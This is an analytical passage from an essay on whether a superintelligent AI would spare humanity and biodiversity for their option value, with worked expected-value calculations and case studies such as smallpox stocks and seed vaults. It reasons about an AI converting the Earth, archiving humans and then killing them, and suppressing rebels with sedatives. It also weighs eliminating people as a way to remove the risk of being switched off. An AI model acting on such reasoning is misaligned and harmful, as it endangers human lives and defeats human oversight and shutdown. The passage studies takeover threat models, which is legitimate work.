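| Some places are more promising than others | 1.2 |
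| The most promising places come first | 1.04 |

Costello and Ward then collected published values for each input. Across the plausible combinations of these values, the richest hectare in the world was worth $1.23 on average and about $300 at most. If researchers knew in advance which species were promising, the average rose to $14. These sums are far too small to pay for much conservation.

A paperclip maximiser wouldn't care about drug revenue, but the reasoning about substitutes applies to anything it might hope to find in living things. Each species would be worth little if others could supply the same thing, and a computer simulation or a designed molecule could also be a substitute. Maier notes that something good only as a means loses its value once a better means is available.

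Proponents reasonably answer that these studies price one more hectare, while conversion would take all of them at once, leaving no substitutes. *The Price of Biodiversity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same distinction between marginal and total value. In Costello and Ward's model, the average value of the richest hectare rises from $1.23 to about $700 if only 62,500 plant species survive. With the 1996 inputs, all the plant species together are worth about $15 billion, more than six times the value of the marginal species multiplied by 250,000.

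Still, biodiversity's total value for developing new drugs may be modest. In *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, Simpson and Craft (1996) counted benefits to patients as well as firms' profits, and found that the losses from even a catastrophic decline in biodiversity would be negligible compared with the value of world production.

The distinction also suggests a compromise that proponents may not like, in which a system that wanted variety would keep a tenth of the habitat and convert the rest. If the number of species grows with roughly the fourth root of the area, as the 1996 study assumed, that tenth would hold about 56% of the species.

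### From ignorance to a probability

The philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the appeal to unknown value in a 1986 essay on the philosophical problems of environmentalism. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the essay, he called the appeal to possible future discoveries of usefulness the argument from ignorance. He objected that if we have no idea at all what a species' extinction would lead to, the result could as easily be good as bad, so our ignorance gives us no reason either to preserve the species or to destroy it.

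Turchin's point that a system can reverse a decision to spare, but not a decision to kill, answers part of this. But it doesn't establish how likely a large benefit is, and without some probability of one, the system has no reason to wait. And if not knowing what something might be good for were enough reason to preserve it, the system would have as much reason to preserve a gravel pit as a living thing.

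Donald Maier, an independent scholar, makes similar points against conservationists. He notes that keeping everything preserves pests and diseases along with useful species. The usual formula for option value also assumes that the decision-maker can list every relevant future state of the world and give each a probability, which Maier calls a startlingly strong claim. Like many economists, he holds that option value doesn't automatically favour conservation. The biologist Daniel Faith defended the concept in *Biodiversity's option value* (2018). Maier replied that conserving biodiversity might well be right, but that option value in Faith's sense gives no reason to think so.

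Maier's most awkward point for the option value argument is that a changed world would teach biologists things that an unchanged one cannot. They could watch extinctions and invasions as they happen instead of reconstructing them from an incomplete fossil record. This complicates the comparison conservationists often make between species and books in a library, because a curious system might learn by disturbing ecosystems. It would still learn more by disturbing a few and keeping the others for comparison, so Maier's point is a stronger argument against leaving every ecosystem alone than for converting the planet.

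The best reply to Sober is that we aren't completely ignorant. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, argues that the appeal to unknown value is really an argument from probability. We can estimate that probability from how often past searches have succeeded. Costello and Ward found estimates of the chance that a plant leads to a commercial drug ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000, with 1 in 10,000 typical. About a quarter of newly approved drugs come from natural sources, while gravel has no comparable record in medicine.

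Some discoveries were unrelated to what anyone was looking for. In the 1960s, biologists found a bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone, and one of its heat-resistant enzymes later made it possible to copy DNA cheaply in any laboratory. An estimate of how often such discoveries happen should also count the disappointments. The drug company Merck invested less than $5 million in a celebrated partnership with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute, and by 2002 the partnership had produced no major discovery.

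These successes served people, whose bodies fall ill. For an indifferent system, the relevant cases are those in which biology helped with something unrelated to keeping organisms alive. Artificial neural networks, for example, began as simplified models of nerve cells, and *Ecosystems and Human Well-being* (Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, 2005) includes the lotus effect, the self-cleaning property of lotus leaves, among its examples of commercial products.

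So it would be unreasonable for a system to put the chance of finding something useful at zero, and for a young system the chance may be fairly high. But p was the chance of finding something worth more than the converted Earth. No base rate exists for that, because people have never had to compare a discovery from nature with what a superintelligence could do with a planet's worth of matter. Past discoveries are enough to answer Sober's objection, but they don't show that p is large enough.

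### Could a system recompute what evolution made?

A superintelligence has no reason to keep living things for their designs, however valuable, if it can easily produce those designs itself. Logical depth, a measure the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, helps judge how hard that would be. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer would need to generate it from its shortest description.

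In one standard version, x is a string of symbols, and one considers every program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest of them:

depth_s(x) = min{time(q) : q outputs x, and length(q) ≤ length(shortest program for x) + s}

The limit on length excludes programs that simply contain a compressible answer. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them at once. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since they have no description shorter than the tosses themselves, and the shortest program contains them and only has to print them. A table of the planets' positions over many centuries is deeper. A short program can produce it from the laws of motion, but has to compute the orbits to do so. Bennett suggested that the value of a message lies in the work its sender has done and its receiver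 doesn't have to repeat.

The amount of information in living things may be small compared with the work that produced it. The biologist E. O. Wilson imagined an encyclopedia with one page for each species, which he estimated would fill 60 metres of shelf per million species. Ten million species would fill 600 metres, but evolution took nearly four billion years to produce their designs. If those designs are deep in Bennett's sense, a system that destroyed them without keeping a copy would need a very long computation to recover them. Bennett proved that a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one.

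It is uncertain how long a superintelligence would have this reason to keep living things. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the whole of evolution. Current AI chips manage very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so repeating that work on them would take 10²⁹ joules. That is about as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 18,000 years, but less than the sun puts out in five minutes. A young system confined to this planet would therefore find it far easier to keep what evolution has already made than to repeat the computation, but one that had surrounded the sun with energy collectors might not. However, the estimate leaves out bodies, chemistry and weather, which could enormously increase the energy needed.

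Rerunning evolution would also produce different organisms, because the mutations and climate accidents would be different. To get the same species back, the system would need a record of those accidents, which it could get only by observing their results. This matters if it wants to know what happened on Earth. If it only wants good enzymes, different organisms may do just as well, and it may not need evolution at all. Evolution relies on random mutations, and engineers who know what they want can often find a design with much less work.

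Depth also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a long computation can produce something a particular system has no use for. Nobody has proved that living things are deep, and no general method exists for calculating an object's depth. If they are deep and the system wants their designs, Bennett's measure gives it a reason to avoid losing them. But copying a genome sequence takes very little time, however long evolution took to produce it, and once the system has the copy, the living animal adds only the information missing from it.

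## Whether samples and records could replace living populations

Extinction is permanent only if nobody can rebuild what died out. The third premise of the option value argument, that records and samples are no substitute for living populations, therefore depends on what a superintelligence could store and rebuild. It may be true of only some organisms.

Turchin himself describes how an AI could preserve humans without keeping a living population. He writes that if an AI thinks it has to destroy human civilisation to start exploring space, it could upload human minds first and re-create the Earth later, when the necessary resources are easier to obtain. He calls this borrowing human atoms. He estimates that information about humans would fit in a few milligrams of computing material, while a space base for a small group of living people would weigh up to several thousand tons. His advice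 to freeze or scan human brains also assumes that matter and computation will probably become easier to obtain.

The 2023 letter sets a stricter condition: before killing humans, the system should make sure it can bring them back. A system that followed Turchin's advice could store brains without knowing whether anyone would ever revive them, while one that met the letter's condition would already have worked out how to revive people and could better judge its archive's value.

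Turchin also gives a reason to keep more than an archive. He argues that nobody knows which information will be critical for long-term survival, so an AI should preserve all of it, and he recommends keeping the Earth as a planet. The strength of this argument depends on how much an archive would miss.

### How complete an archive would have to be

In the worked example, converting the Earth yields 1, and the living Earth has a 1% chance of being worth 10. Sparing it until the system learns the truth is worth 1.08. Now suppose the system has a third choice, which is to build an archive of records and samples and then convert the Earth at once. The archive costs 0.001 and keeps a share s of whatever the living Earth would have been worth. This choice yields

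1 − 0.001 + (0.01 × 10s) = 0.999 + 0.1s

Archiving life and then converting the Earth beats sparing it when s, the share of the possible worth that the archive keeps, is above 81%. If the archive kept 90%, the total would be 1.089 and the system would convert the Earth. If it kept 50%, the total would be 1.049 and the system would spare the Earth.

A perfect archive would be worth 1.099, more than sparing the Earth. A system that spares the Earth and finds it valuable has to keep it, so it never gets the 1 from converting it. With a perfect archive, the system would get both that 1 and the Earth's value. It would also avoid losing value by waiting in the 99 cases out of 100 in which the Earth turns out to be worthless.

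The share s measures value, not the number of species or the amount of data. A collection of genomes might keep nearly all of the value if the system wanted enzymes, but almost none if it wanted to know how human groups negotiate. The system doesn't know in advance what it will want, so s is an average over the possible uses, weighted by their probability and value. Sparing humans is the better choice if the archive would miss more than 19% of the possible value.

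### Two viruses that people eradicated

People have already made a similar choice with smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A vaccination campaign eliminated the disease, but government laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep frozen samples that could infect people if thawed correctly.

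The World Health Organization (WHO) originally planned to destroy these stocks of smallpox virus in 1993, but the United States and other developed countries wanted them for research (The Scientist, *WHO punts on smallpox*). In 2006, WHO's member states could not agree on a new date (CIDRAP News, *WHO defers decision destroying smallpox virus*, 2006). In 2011 they put off the decision for another three years, but reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed once "crucial research" was complete (CIDRAP News, *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*, 2011). By 2024 they had endorsed keeping the virus, partly to help prevent and treat mpox, a related disease. The next review is due by 2029 (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*). WHO inspectors visited the American repository in April and May 2026.

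As the option value argument predicts, governments have kept smallpox only because it might be useful, and they have done so for more than three decades past the first deadline for destroying it. But they have kept it in freezers, after eradicating it everywhere else. A superintelligence that treated humans the same way would preserve its options and kill nearly everyone.

The delays are also imperfect evidence of how much planners value options, because the stocks stay where they are when governments can't agree. Fear of a hidden supply is another reason to keep them. In 2014, six forgotten vials from the 1950s turned up in a Maryland laboratory, and Asher notes that unknown stocks could cause an outbreak or serve as a weapon. A superintelligence acting alone might not face either political disagreement or the threat of hidden stocks.

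Opponents of keeping the smallpox stocks argue that scientists have the full genome sequence and can manufacture vaccines without the virus. But each stored isolate, a sample of the virus from a particular source, may have a slightly different sequence, and a WHO research plan for 2020–2023 still included sequencing 50 of the remaining 88 isolates. Destroying the stocks might be reversible anyway. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company.

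Laboratories began to destroy even the stored samples of rinderpest, a cattle disease that killed 80 to 90% of animals in herds without immunity. The disease was declared eradicated in 2011. The Pirbright Institute in England, which held a large collection of the virus, then ran a project called Sequence and Destroy. Its scientists recorded the genomes and destroyed more than 2,500 samples, the last of them on 14 June 2019, according to The Pirbright Institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019). They kept a minimal number of reference samples.

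*Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020) describes the sequences the project kept, which are 121 full genomes and two nearly complete ones, covering 51 distinct wild viruses and three types of vaccine strain. Almost all of the genomes are 15,882 letters long. A laboratory can make live virus from a DNA copy of such a genome, and scientists have done this for a closely related virus of sheep and goats, using a copy they built entirely from scratch. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) says that advances in synthetic biology make it possible to reconstitute rinderpest "with relative ease".

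Its members have been reducing their stocks accordingly. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues counted 14 institutions that still held rinderpest material in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (2022), and WOAH later counted 12. WOAH's draft resolution of May 2026, *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material*, describes samples of the wild virus as non-essential and says that laboratories should destroy them, with an exception for vaccines and the material needed to produce them.

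For rinderpest, then, s is probably close to 100%, but even this archive has gaps. Earlier researchers had sorted the viruses into three lineages, two of them African, using a stretch of only 322 letters of the genome. When King and colleagues compared complete genomes, the African viruses looked more like one large family with many branches, which fits the history of a single arrival in 1887. Many of the viruses in the earlier studies came from diagnostic samples and nobody had isolated them, so the short stretch is all that remains of them.

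Some of the labels were also wrong. A vaccine strain that Kenyan scientists had supposedly bred from a local virus turned out to be closely related to one from India. In more than half of the genomes, an infected cell that followed the usual rules for reading genes would not produce a protein that the virus needs to enter cells, yet the viruses clearly did produce it. King and colleagues propose several ways they might have managed this, but the sequences alone don't show which is right, and someone might have to rebuild a virus to find out.

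A virus is also unusually easy to rebuild. It doesn't need to learn from parents or grow from an embryo, and the animal cells it does need are still common. Rebuilding an animal requires a suitable egg and usually a womb. A system that had converted the whole living world would have to store those as well, or learn to make them.

### Seeds and frozen cells

A seed contains both a plant's genome and the cells that can use it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic holds more than 1.3 million samples of crop seeds, most of them duplicates of other collections. After the civil war in Syria cut scientists off from a major seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015. They planted the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh ones back to the vault.

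That is how an archive should work, but it depended on farmland and on people who knew how to grow the crops. Most seeds gradually lose the ability to sprout even when frozen, so seed banks regularly have to grow new ones. By one estimate, about 8% of seed plants, including oaks, mangoes and cocoa, have seeds that die if they dry out, which rules out ordinary freezing. Seed banks also suffer accidents. A flood in 2006 and a fire in 2012 ruined much of the Philippines' national crop collection.

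The San Diego Zoo's Frozen Zoo stores living cells from more than 10,000 animals. In 2020, scientists used cells frozen in 1988 to clone a black-footed ferret that had no living descendants. Every other living member of the species descended from seven animals, so the archive supplied genetic variety that the living population had lost, but a domestic ferret had to carry the clone.

Frozen tissue can be lost too. In 2012, a freezer failed at a brain bank near Boston without setting off its alarms, and about a third of the world's largest collection of autism brain samples thawed.

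Even a small annual risk of loss adds up over the time a superintelligence might want to keep an archive. An otherwise perfect archive with a 0.1% chance of being lost each year would have about an 81% chance of surviving 210 years. A superintelligence could reduce that risk by keeping copies in several places. This is easy for data, but harder for frozen tissue, which it would first have to divide or grow.

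### What de-extinction has produced

In April 2025, the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells. Cloning those cells, with domestic dogs as surrogate mothers, produced three surviving pups.

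Colossal estimates that grey wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves a difference of about 12 million letters in a genome of about 2.4 billion. The company chose edits affecting size, build and coat, so the pups may look like dire wolves. Specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature said they were not dire wolves, and Colossal's own chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits.

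The Pyrenean ibex came closer to being brought back. Scientists took skin cells from the last known animal before she died in 2000, and in 2003 a goat gave birth to her clone, which died within minutes because its lungs were malformed. Even a healthy clone could not have restored the population, since all the stored cells came from one female.

We can infer little from these results about what a superintelligence could do. Colossal had to work from badly damaged DNA, and the ibex team had one animal and the methods of 2003. A system that planned an extinction could first collect fresh cells from thousands of individuals. It might also write whole genomes instead of editing existing ones. In January 2025, an international project finished building the last chromosome of a redesigned yeast genome, which has about 12 million letters. The human genome is roughly 250 times as long, but building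 one looks more like an engineering problem than a permanent barrier.

### Copying brains

Turchin also proposes scanning human brains. In October 2024, the FlyWire collaboration published a map of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before cutting up the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare the neurons' wiring with their activity.

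The cubic millimetre required 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in the same detail would take about 2 × 10²¹ bytes. Turchin's few milligrams of material would store exabytes (billions of billions of bytes), around a thousandth of that. But his broader point still holds. DNA can in theory store about 4.5 × 10²⁰ bytes per gram, so the DNA needed to store scans of all eight billion living people would weigh about 35,000 tons, compared with the 80 billion tons needed to house them at Turchin's ten tons each.

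It is less clear what the scans would contain. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but they don't directly show how strong a connection is at a given moment, or most of the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Wiring alone can still be informative. A simple simulation based on the fly map correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. But as with the worm *C. elegans*, a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to predict everything the animal does.

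The mouse team also had to cut its sample into more than 25,000 slices, so anything the team didn't measure while the mouse was alive is lost unless it left some trace in the slices. A system that scanned every human brain this way would have to decide beforehand what was worth measuring.

Freezing would postpone some of those decisions, because the system could examine the tissue again with better instruments. In 2018, researchers won a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its fine wiring intact. Their method uses a chemical that locks proteins in place, so thawing alone would not make the brain work again. Nobody has yet revived a mammal from long-term frozen storage, and a young AI could not count on doing so.

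### What an archive would leave out

Even a perfect copy of an animal's genome would lack whatever the animal learned from others. Conservationists in North America trained captive-bred whooping cranes to migrate by leading them south behind ultralight aircraft, because the birds had no experienced adults to follow. In Australia, about one in eight males of the now very rare regent honeyeater has been singing the songs of other species, apparently because too few older males are left to teach the right one.

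For humans, this problem extends to language and everything else people teach one another. Written records preserve a great deal, but mainly for readers who already know the language. Nobody can read the hundreds of clay tablets from ancient Crete written in a script called Linear A. A superintelligence might do better, and it would have far more text in modern languages. It would have fewer records of skills that people rarely write down, such as how to calm a frightened child. Brain scans might fill some of that gap, if the system could run them as simulations.

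Storing every species separately would also leave out most of the interactions between them. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own small rainforest, ocean and farm. Its designers had chosen the species carefully, but over 16 months the oxygen level fell from about 21% to about 14%, partly because microbes in the rich soil used it up. All the pollinating insects died. Biosphere 2 was small and its designers were not superintelligent, but it illustrates how hard it can be to reassemble an ecosystem from its parts.

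Finally, an archive may lack the answers to questions that its makers didn't think to ask. Physical samples are more useful for such questions than descriptions are. In the 1960s, the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe examined peregrine falcon eggs in old collections and found that the shells had suddenly become thinner in the late 1940s, soon after farmers began using the pesticide DDT. Most of the collectors had died without hearing of DDT, but they had kept the shells. Drawings of the eggs would not have helped him. But even samples can't show how a living population would have responded to something that never happened to it.

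An indifferent system would care about these losses only if they affected its goals. Unlike a conservationist, a paperclip maximiser would care that a honeyeater sang the wrong song only if the right song could help it make paperclips. If the system mainly wanted to learn general principles of biology, a good archive would preserve most of the evidence for them, and s could be high even if the archive left out most of what people value about the living world.

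### What would raise or lower the threshold

The 81% figure depends on the other numbers in the example. If the living Earth might be worth 10, the archive has to keep more than 0.9 − 0.0009/p of the possible worth:

| Probability p that the Earth is valuable | Value of sparing | Share the archive must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.008 | 45% |
| 1% | 1.08 | 81% |
| 10% | 1.89 | 89.1% |
| 50% | 5.49 | 89.8% |

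A system that thinks the Earth is almost certainly worthless gains little from sparing it, so a rough archive is good enough. The archive has to be better if the Earth's possible worth is higher. With p at 1% and a possible worth of 100 instead of 10, the archive would have to keep more than 98% of that worth.

If living humans are dangerous, an archive can replace them while keeping less of their value, because stored humans can't resist. If sparing humans carried a 1% risk that they would switch the system off, and converting the Earth removed that risk, an archive that kept about 70% of their value would be enough. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* notes that advances in synthetic biology made it easier to accept destroying rinderpest stocks, but may also have raised the risk of the virus returning. A superintelligence with the only copy of its archive would face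 less risk of humans returning in this way.

The threshold rises if the archive takes time to build. The example assumes that the system can build it at once, but biologists have not found most species. A system could save time by freezing soil and seawater in bulk without identifying what was in them, though this would miss many larger animals and most of their behaviour. If the delay lost another 0.01, as much as waiting does, the threshold would rise to 91%.

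It would also rise to 91% if the system had to give up its gains from conversion to use the archive, for instance because restoring the living Earth required the whole planet. If both problems applied, even a perfect archive would be slightly worse than sparing, because the system would have waited just as long and ended up with the same living Earth, but would also have spent resources on the archive.

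A young AI could therefore have trouble replacing living populations, because it would not know how to revive a frozen brain or rebuild a large animal, and it might not have time to collect samples of everything. A mature superintelligence would probably have solved many of these problems, so the third premise is much weaker for it. It could also test its archive by restoring a few species and comparing them with living ones. It would need the living populations for that comparison, which gives it a reason to delay conversion until the tests are finished. If the archive passes, it would have much less reason to keep them.

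## From biodiversity to human beings

Even if no archive could replace living things, a superintelligence that wanted to preserve biodiversity would not necessarily keep humans. Humans are one species among perhaps ten million, and many of the others would do better without them. Proponents of the option value argument therefore need a separate reason for keeping humans, and it has to justify keeping more than a few.

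### What only humans have

By the usual measures of biological diversity, humans are not very distinctive. Their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and bonobos around six or seven million years ago, so human extinction would remove only that much evolutionary history. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand, belongs to a line that separated from lizards and snakes about 250 million years ago. If Weitzman's Noah measured distinctiveness this way, he would give the tuatara much higher priority than humans for a place on the ark, other things being equal.

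Humans are distinctive in their behaviour. As far as biologists know, only humans have a language that can express an unlimited range of ideas, and only humans have accumulated knowledge over generations into anything like science. Other animals do have some culture. Chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another, and humpback whales pick up songs from neighbouring populations.

People can also describe what it is like to be in pain or in love, and these reports might interest a system trying to find out why brains produce conscious experience. The system could write similar descriptions itself, but they would be poor evidence if it had learned to write them from human texts. The LessWrong reply to the 2023 letter grants that dreams, hallucinations and the like may be specific to biological brains and useful to an AI, but says that studying them would take only a collection of brains, not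 whole people, let alone billions of them.

Humans are also the only known species that has built AI. Turchin thinks a superintelligence would want to simulate the human past to estimate what kinds of alien AI it might meet. The human example is valuable because there are no others. But it is mostly in the past, records cover much of it, and AIs themselves may be better evidence of how alien AIs would behave.

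The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw a more practical use for the same ability. In the LessWrong thread *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, someone who had interviewed him recalls him saying that keeping humans is a kind of backup, because they would build their way up to superintelligence again if all the machines disappeared. But a backup is supposed to restore the same thing, and people who had lost control of a paperclip maximiser would probably take care not to build another.

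*AI Needs Us?*, another LessWrong post, argues that an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible could not replace humans with a model of them. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to learn what they will do is to let them run. If human society is like this, the AI has to watch real people. The post compares society to a game of billiards, in which small disturbances grow so quickly that anyone predicting the ninth collision has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table.

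A commenter objected that the same argument applies to the digits of pi. Finding more of them also requires computing them, so an AI that simply wanted to learn could use human atoms to build computers for that. The post's author answered that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. But something can be hard to predict, like the weather on Jupiter, without being worth predicting. The system would need a reason to care how human affairs turned out, and once it was much more powerful than humans, little that they did would affect its plans.

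A superintelligence could also create its own variety. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the suggestion that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives. It answers that the system could design AI minds that are far more diverse than humans and take fewer resources to run. This is a strong argument against keeping humans as advisers but a weaker one against keeping them as evidence, because a newly designed mind can't show what evolution produced on Earth.

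### How many humans would be enough

Every human holds some unique information, as Turchin points out, but people have most of their information in common, so each additional person adds less new information.

If a share f of people have some characteristic, a random group of n people will lack it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

If one person in a thousand has a characteristic, a random group of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it, while a group of 10,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If only one person in a million has it, a group of ten million has the same 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. Ten million people are about an eighth of 1% of humanity, and a system that examined people before choosing them could keep fewer people.

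Genes follow this pattern closely. The 1000 Genomes Project sequenced 2,504 people and found about 88 million genetic variants, including nearly all the common ones. Each child is born with roughly 70 new mutations, and only about nine billion different single-letter changes to the genome are possible. Nearly every such change that a person can survive therefore already exists in dozens of people, so a list of single-letter mutations drawn from seven billion people would gain very little from adding the last billion.

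Keeping languages alive takes more people. The world has about 7,000 languages, so keeping 100 speakers of each would require 700,000 people, which is still fewer than one in 10,000 of the people alive today. But a language with only 100 speakers is close to dying out.

An industrial society is much harder to shrink. A few thousand people could not make advanced computer chips, because chip factories depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that even simpler skills depend on population size. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its people seem to have stopped making bone tools. Henrich suggested that this happened because a population of a few thousand had too few experts to learn from. Other researchers dispute both the evidence and the explanation.

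If Henrich is right, a small colony would lose much of what makes humans unusual. This is the best argument for keeping a large population, but it doesn't require eight billion people, since the world had about 2.8 billion in 1956, when the founding workshop of AI research took place at Dartmouth College.

Estimates of the smallest population that could survive vary widely, and several come from research on long space voyages. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a starting crew of 98 would be enough if strict rules governed who could have children together and how many. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 40,000 people for a voyage of only about 150 years, with a range of roughly 14,000 to 44,000, because he wanted the travellers to stay in good health despite inbreeding and at least one severe catastrophe. A 2007 review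 of 212 species by Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median minimum of 4,169 individuals. A system would need to keep the fewest people if it controlled their reproduction and accepted more risk of losing them all.

The LessWrong reply to the 2023 letter would keep only a few thousand people, but it accepts some of the letter's reasons for not killing everyone, such as the possibility that an AI doesn't fully understand its own goals. It objects to keeping billions because people who resented losing power could build rival AIs, and because supporting a population free to reproduce could take more resources with each generation. It recommends moving the few thousand to a space habitat, along with breeding populations of any other species the AI wants. If the people rebelled, the AI could release sedatives or turn off the life support.

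This plan depends heavily on the claim that humans would never stop plotting against the AI, but their plotting matters only if they could still harm it. If they couldn't, its main reason to keep a few thousand people rather than a few million would be that fewer people use fewer resources. It could also reduce the population without killing anyone. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, largely because owners stopped breeding animals that cars and tractors had replaced.

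### Humans as a threat to other species

In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) tries to make the arguments less centred on humans by extending the 2023 letter's plea to the whole ecosystem. But a system that valued the ecosystem for its variety would find that humans were destroying it.

In 2019, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, estimated that around one million animal and plant species (about one in eight) were at risk of extinction, many within decades. People had significantly altered three quarters of the land surface. IPBES listed five main direct causes of nature's decline, all driven by human activity. In order of damage done, they were: changes in how people use land and sea, direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

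So if the system leaves humans as they are, it permanently loses other options while it waits. Many of the species at risk don't have scientific names yet.

Conservationists sometimes kill animals of a common species to protect a rare one. In 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because they were displacing the northern spotted owl. A system that valued species only for their variety could reason about humans the same way.

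A superintelligence that wanted to protect biodiversity would have gentler choices than reducing the number of people. Crops and livestock take up more than a third of the world's land, and Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that humanity could feed itself on about three quarters less farmland if it gave up animal products. A superintelligence could presumably find still more efficient ways to produce food. It might then restrict only where people lived and what they ate. IPBES found that nature was generally declining more slowly on land that Indigenous peoples manage, so the damage depends on how people live as well as on how many there are.

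How strictly the system would restrain humans depends on how much it values each species. If other species can supply nearly everything that a lost one would have offered, as the drug-discovery studies suggest, the system may lose little when a million species go extinct. It would then have little reason to restrain humans, but also little reason to spare most ecosystems. Biodiversity would protect human freedom only if it were valuable enough for the system to give up converting the Earth, but not so valuable that the system would prevent people from damaging it.

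### What kind of life the system would preserve

Turchin's letter reproduces a Reddit user's list of ways an AI might treat humans, based on how humans treat animals. The AI might mostly leave humans alone, like wildlife, but kill some of those who caused problems. It might keep them as livestock to produce information or, at worst, brain tissue. It might also keep them as pets, or as working animals that do whatever they still do better than the AI. Under any of these arrangements, the AI would keep the option of finding another use for humans later.

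The conditions in which humans lived would depend on what the system wanted to keep. A small captive colony with controlled breeding could preserve most of the common genetic variation. To preserve languages, the system would need separate communities that raised their own children, perhaps on a managed reserve. If it wanted to observe science or politics on a large scale, it might need something close to a free society.

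Conservationists can save a species without leaving it free. In 1987, American biologists captured the last wild California condor. That put all 27 surviving birds in captivity, where the biologists decided which would mate. There are now more than 500 condors, and over half live in the wild. The biologists released condors because they wanted the species to live in the wild again, but a superintelligence that kept humans only in case it needed them later might not want them to live freely.

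One commenter on the 2023 letter worried that pleading with an AI to preserve humanity might reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of vast suffering, and wasn't confident that any of the letter's arguments would encourage an AI to maintain lives worth living. *If Anyone Builds It* says that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

Turchin replies that a paperclip maximiser would have few practical reasons to torture people, and that torturing them would ruin their value in any trade with aliens who cared about them. This makes deliberate cruelty less likely, but people could still suffer through neglect or painful experiments, just as hens can suffer on poultry farms even though few farmers want them to.

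A more hopeful reply is that a system that wanted to learn from humans would have to leave them free, because interference would spoil the evidence. Captivity had a similar effect in research on wolves. In the 1940s, Rudolf Schenkel described captive wolves as competing for rank, which helped to popularise the idea of the alpha wolf. But zoos had often put unrelated adults together in a small space. In 1999, the biologist David Mech reported that a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents.

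This gives the system a reason for restraint, but only towards as many societies as it needs to observe. It could experiment on the rest. Even the societies it left alone might not be fully free. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagines thousands of planets where real people live their own lives under an artificial sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*.

Lives without interference can also go badly. Turchin's minimum standard for a benevolent AI includes preventing death and unbearable suffering, but an observer protecting its evidence might let epidemics and wars continue. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men in Alabama who had untreated syphilis. The men lived at home and went about their own lives, but researchers kept them from getting penicillin even after it became the standard treatment, because curing them would have ended the study.

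## What it would cost a superintelligence to spare the Earth

A system that left humans on Earth would give up some energy, matter, time and safety. The energy is negligible compared with what the sun produces. The other losses depend on how quickly the system wants to expand and whether humans can still threaten it.

### Energy and matter

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At the Earth's distance d, about 149.6 million kilometres, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with a radius R of 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the sun's output is therefore

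πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A system that surrounded the sun with energy collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that much.

Turchin's figure for human atoms is lower still, at less than one part in a hundred billion of the easily available matter, but it is based on the mass of a space habitat. The bodies of eight billion people weigh only around 400 million tons, or about three parts in a hundred trillion of that matter. A habitat also wouldn't preserve their environment. The Earth makes up about half of the solid matter in the inner solar system, so keeping the whole planet means giving up far more matter than keeping only its inhabitants.

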